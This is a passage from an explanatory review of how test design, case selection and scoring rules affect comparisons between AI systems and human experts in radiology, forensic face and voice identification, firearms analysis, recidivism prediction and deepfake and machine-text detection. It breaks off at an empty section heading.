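The radiologists scored 84.8% without those images and 85.2% with them. Leaving the images out cuts the radiologists' lead from 16.5 points to 5.3. The AI passes two of the ten examinations if the images are left out and none if they count as wrong answers, while the average radiologist passed four. Whether to leave the images out depends on the claim. A hospital that plans to send the AI only chest and limb radiographs can ignore the other images, but anyone who says the AI could replace a radiologist has to count them.

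On the images it could read, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.6%, close to the radiologists' 84.1%, but its specificity was 75.2%, compared with their 87.3%. The AI's figures count findings it labelled as doubtful as abnormalities. Ignoring those findings would have raised its specificity to 90.4%, but it would have missed more than a sixth of the abnormalities it had caught, and its overall accuracy would have barely changed.

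The published results also show that selecting only difficult images would have favoured the AI. On the 20 of 300 radiographs that more than half of the radiologists got wrong, the AI scored 50% and the average radiologist about 28%. On the 148 that more than 90% of the radiologists got right, the AI scored 91% and the radiologists at least 92%. A researcher who built a test from the 20 hardest images could truthfully report that the AI was far more accurate than recently qualified radiologists, even though it ranked 26th of 27 candidates over all the images it could read.

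All 26 radiologists had passed the real examination but none passed all ten mocks, so the mocks were probably harder. The AI dates from 2022 and looked for only seven kinds of abnormality, so its rank is weak evidence about current systems. The effect of leaving out unreadable images, however, does not depend on the AI's age.

### Hard cases that favour radiologists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* works in the opposite direction. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) call it "deliberately spectrum-biased". They wanted cases that separate novices from experts, because many earlier claims of expert-level AI rested on common diseases with clear signs. Two radiologists chose 50 difficult scans from colleagues' submissions. Each scan had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone, and both radiologists had to have seen such a case in the previous five years.

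Four board-certified radiologists scored 83% and four trainees scored 45%. The best of five general-purpose AI models, GPT-5, scored 30%. Judges gave half a mark for a partly correct diagnosis.

The selection rules help explain the radiologists' score. If two experts have both seen a kind of case recently and agree that the image is enough to diagnose it, other experts will probably recognise it too. The rules exclude cases that would leave the experts unsure. The set also has no routine scans, so it cannot show whether the gap between the AI and radiologists is smaller on ordinary work. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, since general-purpose models also trailed radiologists in assessing the position of tubes and lines in the chest X-rays that Güzel and colleagues used.

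The models improved quickly on the same images. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface. Three runs through its programming interface averaged 57%, with individual runs between 52% and 60%.

It is less certain than the title suggests that Gemini overtook the trainees. In the original results, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Their overall score is reported as 45%, but those three scores can't average so low, and weighted by the number of cases they average about 56%. If the breakdown is right and the total is wrong, Gemini was behind the trainees in one test and level with them in the other. Even if the 45% is correct, Gemini's lead of six points on 50 cases is a difference of three cases.

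A second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and a new scoring rule. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each judge rates its confidence and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, and a confident wrong one loses the same number. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best model and was nearly level with the radiologists.

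The same answers therefore show either a near tie or a wide human lead, depending on the scoring. The confidence-weighted score matters more for a patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot, because nobody is there to catch a confident mistake. It is a weaker measure of whether a model can recognise disease. The RadLE team found that several models would have scored much better by declining more cases, which looks more like a badly chosen threshold for answering than an inability to read scans.

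### The leads that survive

Some AI leads over human readers have never been tested under the conditions that would show whether they hold. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI on abdominal X-rays of young children with a suspected bowel blockage. The cases avoid the crudest spectrum problem because the children without the condition had also come to an emergency department with suspicious symptoms. The AI's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.68 for an experienced paediatric radiologist and 0.57 and 0.65 for two trainees.

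Much of that gap comes from the scoring. The radiologists' AUCs equal the average of their sensitivity and specificity, as they would if calculated from a single yes-or-no operating point, while the AI's AUC uses its whole curve. Under the standard bell-curve model, the experienced radiologist's 46.9% sensitivity and 89.0% specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.79, which shrinks the AI's lead from 18 points to about 7. Physicians also have a much better test in ultrasound, which detects the condition with over 97% sensitivity and specificity, so the AI's practical use would be to help decide which children need an ultrasound.

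Few AI leads over specialists have persisted in tests with both representative cases and normal clinical information. In the clearest example, McKinney and colleagues found that AI beat the first reader in UK screening by a small margin, 1.2 percentage points in specificity and 2.7 in sensitivity, but had no lead over the two readers' joint decision. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also found a small AI lead over the original screening radiologists, but on an enriched test set.

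AI's larger leads over specialists did not last. The prostate AI's lead became a tie, and the skin algorithm that had matched dermatologists on photographs did worse than physicians who had seen the patients. In a prospective trial, one skin AI kept a large lead over novices but only matched specialists. The Stockholm study found that a mammography AI could match two radiologists but did not beat them. The clinical evidence of an advantage is strongest for radiologists who use AI over radiologists who do not.

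## What do comparisons in forensics and criminal justice show?

Police and courts often need to know whether two photographs or two voice recordings are of the same person. Some of the earliest claims that machines outperform people concern faces. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported that a system had beaten people for the first time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs. The system, GaussianFace, judged 98.52% of pairs correctly, compared with 97.53% for people.

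The human score came from an earlier experiment with cropped photographs. Cropping removes cues around the face, so people might have scored higher on the full pictures. Both scores were also close to 100%, which left little room to detect a difference between human and AI performance.

Harder photographs gave a different result. Blanton (2016) judged that machines had closed the gap with people for photographs taken under controlled conditions, but needed to improve when age, pose, lighting and expression varied. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested a publicly available algorithm from 2015 on pairs of photographs they had selected for difficulty. Its AUC was 0.68, the same as the median for undergraduate students.

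### Choosing pairs with an algorithm's help

O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), compared seven algorithms with students on pairs of photographs taken in different lighting. They had 128 million possible pairs, so they used an older face recognition method to select easy and difficult ones. Two photographs of the same person counted as difficult if their similarity score from the older method was more than two standard deviations below the average for such pairs, and as easy if it was more than two above. For photographs of different people, pairs with high scores counted as difficult and those with low scores as easy.

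In the main experiment, 49 students saw each of 240 pairs for two seconds. Three of the seven algorithms beat them on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones. The short viewing time probably does not explain these results, because students in another experiment did no better with unlimited time.

The easy pairs were selected to be easy for a machine, which may explain why more algorithms beat the students on them. But the students also found these pairs easier, so the selection helped both sides. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, each group of pairs came from roughly the most extreme 2% of its kind. The experiment therefore doesn't show who would win on typical pairs.

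Later results also depended on the kind of image. In *Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2012), algorithms were never less accurate than people on frontal photographs with varied lighting and appearance. In *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments*, Phillips and O'Toole (2014) reviewed a series of such tests and concluded that algorithms were consistently better on frontal photographs, while people were better on video and on difficult pairs of still images.

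An extreme way to find difficult pairs is to keep the ones that algorithms get wrong. Rice and colleagues did this in a 2013 experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe. Every same-person pair in their set had a lower similarity score than every different-person pair, so the algorithms had an AUC of zero by design.

People could still use cues outside the face, as the title of the 2013 paper *Unaware Person Recognition from the Body When Face Identification Fails* suggests. If people outperform AI on such pairs, the result is useful evidence about identifying people from whole photographs, but weaker evidence that people are better at comparing faces.

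### Twenty pairs of faces

Phillips and colleagues (2018) ran a much broader comparison, with five groups of people and four algorithms. Facial examiners carry out slow, rigorous comparisons that can support testimony in court, while facial reviewers make faster ones that can generate leads. Super-recognisers have a strong natural ability to recognise faces but no formal training. Fingerprint examiners and students were the control groups.

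The test had only 20 pairs, because that was how many the facial examiners were willing to compare over three months. The researchers started from 9,307 photographs of 507 people and built two pools of difficult pairs:

- For the first pool, they took pairs that algorithms from 2006 had found hard. They then looked at the best-performing quarter of students in earlier experiments and kept the 168 pairs on which those students had made the most errors.
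- For the second pool, they drew on the pairs that the 2006 algorithms had got completely wrong.

They then sorted both pools by how difficult forensic examiners had found the pairs in an earlier test with a 30-second limit. The final set had 12 pairs from the first pool and eight from the second. Twelve of the 20 showed the same person.

| Judge | People tested | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
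| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | – | 0.68 |
| 2016 algorithm | – | 0.76 |
| First 2017 algorithm | – | 0.85 |
| Second 2017 algorithm | – | 0.96 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical facial examiner. The best algorithm outscored 73% of the face specialists, but 35% of the facial examiners outscored it. In every group except the students, at least one person made no errors.

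The best algorithm's lead over the median examiner is too small to show which is better. The test had 12 same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs, so the AUC is based on 96 comparisons between one pair of each kind. The algorithm ranked about 92 of them correctly and the median examiner about 89. A single misjudged pair can affect several comparisons, so swapping one pair for another could have put the examiner ahead.

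The selection may also have favoured the newer algorithms. Errors by people and by the 2006 algorithms helped determine which pairs entered the test, but errors by the newer algorithms did not. If the newer algorithms tend to make errors on different pairs, the test left out many of the pairs they would have got wrong.

Working conditions also differed between the human groups. Students took the test in one session, while the other groups had three months, and the facial examiners used their own laboratories' tools. The fingerprint examiners are a better control than the students because they had general forensic training and the same three months as the facial examiners. Their median was still 0.17 below the facial examiners', which suggests that expertise with faces matters.

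Combining judges helped more than choosing the best individual. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four facial examiners, or of three super-recognisers, the median AUC reached 1.0. Averaging the ratings of ten students gave only 0.88, less than one typical facial examiner. One examiner combined with the best algorithm also reached a median of 1.0 and was more accurate than two examiners combined. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner's judgement did not help. Since 1.0 is the highest possible score, a test of 20 pairs cannot show which of the successful combinations is best.

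For a court, a confident mistake can matter more than the AUC. The facial examiners gave the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of pairs showing different people, or about four of 456 judgements. The researchers did not set a threshold for the algorithms, so they have no comparable figure. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at high confidence, whereas examiners used the whole scale, a difference that would also be easy to miss in an AUC.

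In some jobs, software searches a database first, and a person then checks the faces it suggests. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* includes a test modelled on this work at passport offices, in which super-recognisers scored 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that use facial recognition software to choose similar-looking wrong faces. This makes the tests realistic for people who review a computer's suggestions. Using them to compare those people with the same software would be unfair, because the software already rates the wrong faces as similar.

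The 2018 results are weak evidence about current face recognition, since the best algorithm dates from 2017 and the algorithms were improving quickly. They are better evidence about people, and they show that a figure for "human performance" on one set of faces can be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.0.

### Could a judge simply listen?

In a 2018 appeal hearing in Ontario, a lawyer asked the voice expert Geoffrey Morrison why the judge could not just listen to the recordings and decide who was speaking. Morrison and others tested that idea in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022). They compared listeners with a system that uses a neural network to measure how similar two voices are.

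The researchers built 61 pairs of recordings, and in 31 of them both recordings had the same speaker. Each pair imitated the recordings in a real case, with a noisy telephone call and an interview in an echoing room. The researchers chose the speakers and clips at random instead of looking for difficult pairs. All the speakers were Australian men, and the 169 listeners were Australian, North American or Spanish-speaking.

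The system classified 87% of the pairs correctly, and every listener did worse. Basu and colleagues preferred a measure that also takes confidence into account. Each listener stated how many times more likely the voices' properties would be if there were one speaker instead of two, or the reverse. This number is a likelihood ratio, $\Lambda$. A ratio of 100 strongly favours one speaker, 1/100 strongly favours two, and 1 favours neither. The cost of a set of answers is

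$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2(1+\Lambda_j)\right],$$

where the first sum covers the $N_s$ same-speaker pairs and the second covers the $N_d$ different-speaker pairs. Lower is better, and a judge who always answers 1 has a cost of 1. The system's cost was 0.42 and the best listener's was 0.51. For 104 of the 169 listeners, the cost was 1 or more, so their answers were no more useful than saying nothing.

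These listeners may still have been able to tell voices apart. Suppose someone is right on 72% of both kinds of pair. Their cost is 0.87 if they always express their choice as a ratio of 2, but 1.87 if they make the same choices and always use 100. Similarly, in the experiment, a listener who always entered 2 had a cost of 0.93, and one who nearly always entered 100 had a cost of 2.29.

The system had an advantage here because its developers had calibrated it on recordings made under the same conditions. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers too. Basu and colleagues replied that nobody calibrates a judge's answers in court, so uncalibrated answers better reflect what a judge would do. The system also beat the listeners on plain accuracy, so calibration does not explain its whole lead.

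The test also handicapped the system because the researchers cut the recordings to about 15 seconds to avoid tiring the listeners. On a larger set of full-length recordings, the system's cost had been 0.21, half its cost in the test.

Lay listeners are the right baseline for the legal question because courts in common-law systems should admit expert testimony only if it can help the judge or jury reach a decision they could not make unaided. The listeners were online recruits with university degrees. A judge might take more care than they did, but even the best listeners, who presumably took care, performed worse than the system.

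The listeners Basu and colleagues tested are the wrong baseline for a claim that their system outperforms forensic experts. They cite earlier studies in which trained practitioners matched or beat automatic systems, though the technology has since improved. They also infer that their system would beat police officers and interpreters, whom they did not test. That is plausible for unfamiliar voices, but an officer who has listened to a suspect's calls for months may know the voice, and the experiment did not cover familiar voices.

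None of the 57 other listeners who could see the system's output for each pair had a lower cost than the system itself. The best had a cost of 0.43, slightly above the system's, though one listener was more accurate than the system, at 89%.

### A jury and a biased sample

Juries can discuss what they hear, so Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, tested 23 groups of 5 to 12 people. Each group listened to the same recordings over a video call and agreed on an answer. The groups did better than individuals and better than an average of their own members' separate answers. The system still scored better than 18 of the 23 groups.

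The groups had time for only 12 pairs. To choose them, the researchers ranked the original pairs by the system's output and sampled evenly from its strongest to its weakest answers. This gave the system's unusual mistakes too much weight and raised its cost from 0.42 to 0.60. When the researchers drew random samples of the same size, the most common cost was 0.41. Only one group had a cost below 0.42, but the groups might also have done better on random pairs, so the true gap between them and the system is uncertain.

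On plain error rates, the result depended on how the researchers treated an answer of exactly 1, meaning that the group could not decide.

| Undecided answers | Groups worse than the system | Groups equal to it | Groups better than it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Left out | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The system never gave an answer of 1. Leaving out undecided answers therefore let the groups skip pairs that the system had to judge.

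### Inconclusive answers

Forensic examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive. This works like difficulty filtering, except that the person being tested chooses which items to drop. If an examiner makes 100 comparisons, calls 20 inconclusive and gets four of the other 80 wrong, the error rate is 5% when inconclusive comparisons are excluded.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate | Error rate if all 100 were inconclusive |
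|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 80, or 5% | Undefined |
| Count them as correct | 4 of 100, or 4% | 0% |
| Count them as errors | 24 of 100, or 24% | 100% |

An AI that has to answer all 100 and gets ten wrong would score lower than this examiner under the first two rules and 14 points higher under the third. None of the rules is fair in every case. An examiner who never reached a conclusion would get a perfect score if inconclusive answers counted as correct, but counting them as errors would penalize an examiner for admitting that a badly damaged bullet carries too little information.

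This choice is central to a long dispute about firearms evidence. Examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether a particular gun fired them. In a "black-box" study, researchers give examiners samples whose origin is known and score only their conclusions. Monson, Smith and Bajic describe an FBI and Ames Laboratory study designed to test qualified examiners at accredited US laboratories in this way. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reports that recent studies have typically published error rates below 1%, but that critics object to how these studies handle inconclusive answers.

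*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) explains that the first publications often divide wrong conclusions by all answers, including inconclusive ones, which gives the same error rate as counting inconclusive answers as correct. Dror and Scurich are among those who regard inconclusive answers as potential errors, while Arkes and Koehler argue that error rates may ignore them. The dispute also matters for fingerprints and other fields that use black-box studies.

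CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a compromise in which inconclusive answers are always counted, either as correct or as errors depending on the purpose. They count as correct when assessing the individual examiner, who may have been right not to decide, and as errors when assessing the whole process, which did not give the court an answer on whether the gun matched.

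*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* reports that the use of inconclusive answers differs greatly between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners gave inconclusive answers notably more often when the samples came from different guns. These examiners may have a low rate of false matches but still fail to rule out a suspect's gun in many cases where they could have. A comparison with AI should therefore report results for same-gun and different-gun samples separately.

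Results may also depend on whether examiners know they are being tested. If they do, they can avoid risk by giving more inconclusive answers when these don't count against them. *Rifling Through the Evidence* (Smith, 2026) describes how Peter Stout, the head of Houston's forensic laboratory, began giving analysts a disguised test in 2015. This is closer to ordinary work, but it covers only one laboratory.

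The dispute is not settled. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) criticises the design and statistics of the existing studies. A 2025 analysis by Scurich has also drawn criticism, and Undark (2026), where Smith's article first appeared, reports that the journal is investigating concerns about the paper. Until researchers agree on the human error rate, a claim that an AI beats firearms examiners could depend mostly on the scoring rule.

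Fingerprint experts' results also vary with the number of people who judge each print. Bali and colleagues cite an experiment by Tangen and colleagues in which experts with unlimited time missed 15% of matching prints on average and wrongly matched 2.8% of non-matching prints. Taking the most common answer from three experts cut these rates to 4% and 0%. For novices, the same procedure raised the false-match rate from 60% to 71%, because most of them made the same mistakes.

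A fair comparison would let the AI decline to answer too. In the example above, researchers could let it drop the 20 comparisons it is least certain about, then compare its errors on the other 80 with the examiner's four. The AI and the examiner might drop different comparisons, so the researchers should also report the results when both have to answer all 100.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

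Test conditions can also hide an algorithm's advantage over people. In the US, courts and parole boards use risk assessment tools to estimate whether someone will reoffend. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that COMPAS, a widely used tool, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested how far that result depended on the conditions of the experiment.

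Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

Three features of the experiment probably helped the participants. The descriptions contained little except strong predictors, so there was little to distract them. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right, which a judge may never find out. And 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so people who expected about half to reoffend were close to the actual rate.

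Lin and colleagues varied all three, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants. They first repeated the original conditions and got almost the same result. They then asked other participants to predict only arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer. Only some participants received feedback.

| Outcome | Share arrested | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Predicting no arrests at all |
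|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Removing feedback made little difference when nearly half the defendants were arrested again. When only 11% were, removing feedback widened COMPAS's lead over people from 6 percentage points to 29. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told participants how rare these arrests were, but people still overestimated the risk. Feedback corrected much of this, though the accuracy figures for people with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn.

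The 29-point lead is weak evidence that COMPAS can pick out dangerous people, because predicting that nobody would be arrested was just as accurate. It mostly shows that people set their threshold badly for a rare outcome. Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and COMPAS ranked defendants by risk, to measure whether people could tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

For this they used two other sets of cases, which let them add ten risk factors, such as employment and drug or alcohol problems. People and a simple statistical model ranked defendants about equally well when both had only the original five facts. With the added factors, the model improved, while people improved little or not at all.

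The gap between participants and algorithms was clearest in a set where 9% of people returned to prison. With the fuller descriptions, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely more than the 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% according to an existing risk assessment tool and 80% according to the researchers' own model. About 176 of the 1,954 people in that set returned to prison, so the existing tool would have placed about 28 more of them in the high-risk half than the participants did. The gap was smaller in the set with a 29% base rate, with 57% for participants, 62% for the tool and 66% for the model.

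Algorithms were therefore more accurate than people when the outcome was rare and people received no feedback, and they ranked defendants better when more information was available. Both conditions are common in real courts, so Dressel and Farid's near tie is a poor guide to how people and algorithms compare there. But their result holds for short descriptions of defendants when about half reoffend, and it shows that a commercial tool may add little if a few simple facts contain most of the useful information.

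Neither experiment tested judges. Professionals might know more than online participants about which facts matter, but they also have to deal with irrelevant or misleading information, which Lin and colleagues deliberately left out. The reference standard also has a weakness because it counts new arrests or returns to prison, not new crimes. If someone reoffends without being caught, a low-risk prediction counts as correct. If police watch some groups more closely than others, a tool can score better by predicting where the police will look.

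## What do comparisons in detecting fakes, machine-written text and lies show?

Researchers who test whether people can spot fakes usually know which items are fake, because they made the fakes themselves. This also lets them decide how convincing the fakes are, which has a large effect on the human score.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) describes an online test with 120 pictures of men and women. The real ones came from a random sample of captioned web photographs, excluding celebrities and poor-quality pictures. To make the fakes, Pavão gave the captions to the image generator Midjourney, ran each one several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 participants completed 233 rounds of 20 pictures and were right 54% of the time (56% on real pictures and 52% on fakes).

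Pavão acknowledges that this selection biases the test, but argues that the aim was to measure people on the hardest cases and that people who post generated portraits also choose the best ones. The second argument is reasonable for pictures meant to deceive, but weaker for the many that are not, and the title doesn't distinguish between them.

Keeping only the best fakes can lower people's scores a lot. Suppose a fifth of a generator's pictures are convincing, and people spot 50% of the convincing fakes and 90% of the others. They would spot 82% of unselected fakes. If a researcher generates four versions of each picture and keeps a convincing one whenever there is one, 59% of the fakes in the test would be convincing and people would spot 66% of the fakes overall.

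People's accuracy on individual pictures in Pavão's test ranged from 26% to 87%. Each picture received only about 39 answers, so luck alone could have spread the scores from roughly 33% to 74%, but some pictures were clearly harder than others. Pavão did not test a detector (a program that classifies media as real or fake), so the result shows that people find these pictures hard but not that AI does better.

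### Videos that fool people and videos that fool detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI, often to imitate a real person. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, deliberately chose deepfakes that varied in how convincing they were. They took 60 face-swapped videos from a collection Facebook had released for a detection contest and sorted them by eye into five groups, from "very easy" to "very difficult". They added the 60 original videos and had about 19 people at a Swiss research institute judge each video.

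The viewers recognised 71.1% of the "easy" fakes but only 24.5% of the "very difficult" ones, and they correctly called 82.2% of the originals real. If their accuracy on originals stayed the same, they would score 77% on a test split evenly between originals and easy fakes, and 53% if the fakes were all very difficult. The second figure is almost the same as Pavão's.

Korshunov and Marcel also tested four detectors, which had AUCs of almost 1 on videos from the collections used to train them. All four did worse than people on the Facebook videos, where the human AUC was 0.87. The detectors had the most trouble with fakes that people found easy to spot, while some did well on fakes that fooled most viewers. A test made of obvious fakes would therefore have favoured people, and a test made of convincing ones could have favoured some detectors.

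The human AUC probably overstates how well one viewer could tell fake from real. Viewers could answer only "fake", "real" or "I do not know", so the curve seems to be based on the share of viewers who chose each answer, which makes it closer to a panel's score.

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) compared people with the detector that had won the same contest, using videos from that contest. Across two online studies with 15,016 participants, ordinary people and the detector were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the detector's prediction did better than people or the detector alone, but a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

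The size of the gap between the detector and people depends on which people are tested and which measure is used. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the detector classified 78% of 54 videos correctly. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) gives an average of 66% for Groh's 304 paid participants, so the detector led the average individual by 12 percentage points. But when Groh and colleagues averaged many people's judgements of each video, the crowd performed about as well as the detector.

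The detector's 78% accuracy may reflect a badly placed threshold as well as limited ability. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for the detector on the same 54 videos. Under the standard bell-curve model, a detector with that AUC could reach about 88% accuracy with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

### Do people win on video and machines on still images?

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and detectors on images of faces and on videos. In the first study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 100 real faces and 100 computer-generated ones. The researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws such as warping. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates watched 35 real videos and 35 deepfakes from the Facebook collection, each ten seconds long.

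| Test | Judge | Real items correct | Fake items correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces | People | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Still faces | Better of two detectors | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Videos | People | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Videos | Better of two detectors | 14% | 83% | 49% |

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that machines are better at detecting fake images and people at detecting fake videos. They suggest that people benefit from cues such as movement. That may be true, but the two tests also differed in how well the detectors suited the fakes. For still images, they chose detectors known to work on the kind of generator that had made the faces. For video, they excluded detectors trained on the Facebook collection, to avoid testing them on familiar material.

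That is a sensible way to test how detectors handle new material, but it can't show that people are better at video in general. The contest-winning detector in Groh's study scored 78% on other videos from the same collection, 15 points more than the undergraduates scored here. The two sets of videos may differ in difficulty, but the choice of detector could easily explain the reversal.

The video detector also called almost everything fake, including 86% of the real videos. If fakes made up more than about 65% of the test, the detector would beat people on overall accuracy, even if both kept the same error rates on real and fake videos.

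Experiments with speech provide cleaner evidence about familiarity, because the recordings and listeners stayed the same while the detectors' training changed. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), detectors trained on similar recordings had a perfect AUC of 1, detectors trained on different material had 0.25, and individual listeners had 0.74. Averaging many listeners' answers raised the human AUC to 0.96. Hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand barely helped listeners.

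An AUC of 0.25 is much worse than guessing. The detector picked up a difference between real and fake recordings, but it tended to rank the real ones as more likely to be fake. Reversing its scores would have raised its AUC to 0.75, about the same as one listener's, but a user couldn't know to do this without the correct answers.

### Fakes in circulation

A detector meant for social media needs to be tested on the fakes that appear there. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or through a free detection service. Users often submitted things they couldn't judge, so hard-to-judge items, both real and fake, are probably more common in this collection than in an ordinary social media feed.

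The open-source columns in the table average three detectors for each type of media.

| Media | Open-source AUC on earlier tests | Open-source AUC on 2024 media | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report average AUC losses of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores for the three video detectors imply a loss of about 41%. Even a 41% loss leaves a detector little better than guessing. Unfamiliar material caused much of the loss. After training on 60% of the new collection, the best open-source video detector's AUC on the rest rose from 0.63 to 0.82.

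Chandra and colleagues also conclude that commercial detectors are less accurate than human forensic analysts, but they didn't test any analysts. They inferred that analysts are at least 90% accurate because the head of the labelling team reviewed a sample of other members' labels and disagreed with fewer than 10%. The team's labels were also the standard used to score the detectors.

Unlike the detectors, the team's members could also search for the original recording, read fact-checkers' articles and leave out anything they could not label. But most disagreements between the reviewer and the original labeller were about whether to label an item at all. For at most 2.1% of items, one chose real and the other fake, so trained analysts with access to sources may well exceed 90%. A fair comparison would give new analysts the same files and a fixed amount of time, and include the items the team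 could not label.

Two other choices helped the detectors. When a detector could not process a file, the researchers left that file out of its score. When they could not trace the source of a suspicious recording, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which inflates the commercial detectors' audio scores.

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that detectors still struggled with five-second clips from newer video generators, and that people did better. One of the stronger detectors had an AUC of only 0.69. People were usually right when they called a clip fake, but the share of fakes they caught varied more. The detectors included MesoNet, which dates from 2018, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems.

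AI may not outperform human judges even when a test set consists of fakes that fool people. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one such test set, Chameleon, on which the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance. The paper also reports that simple changes to image quality defeat most open-source detectors. In Korshunov and Marcel's study, by contrast, some detectors caught the fakes that people missed.

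### Who is reading the machine-written text?

Two well-known experiments on machine-written text seem to contradict each other. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found that people did no better than guessing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that a group of five readers made one mistake in 300 articles.

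Clark and colleagues paid 780 crowd workers to judge five short passages each, from stories, news articles and recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2, but 49.9% when they came from the newer GPT-3. Russell and colleagues used complete magazine and newspaper articles of up to 1,000 words, and had AI models write new articles to match their titles and subtitles. In their first experiment, they gave the same 60 articles to people who often used language models for writing and to people who did not.

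| | Crowd workers | People who did not write with AI | People who often wrote with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Clark and colleagues | Russell and colleagues | Russell and colleagues |
| Number of people | 390 | 4 | 5 |
| Text length | About 100 words | Up to 1,000 words | Up to 1,000 words |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 95% |

The last two columns used the same texts and instructions, so the difference between them shows the effect of the readers. Frequent users were about 43 points more accurate. The first two columns have nearly equal scores, although they differ in almost everything, including the model, text length and pay. Longer articles and better pay therefore did little to help people without the relevant experience, unless GPT-4o's writing was hard enough to spot to cancel out the benefit.

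With only nine people, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers first noticed one reader who did almost perfectly, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, and all five were at least 90% accurate on these articles. They also did well as a group on 240 new articles, so their success was not just the result of selecting people who got lucky in the first round. It is less clear that using AI made them good, because people who edit text for a living may notice more anyway. The five readers might also do worse on 100-word passages, which contain fewer clues.

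Clark and colleagues tried briefly training crowd workers with written advice, practice passages with explanations, and side-by-side comparisons, but the best method raised accuracy only to 55%. Many untrained workers had relied on spelling and grammar, and some expected a machine to make mistakes. The inexperienced readers in the later study also associated correct grammar with human writers, whereas the frequent users knew that people make more errors than AI does.

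### False alarms on human writing

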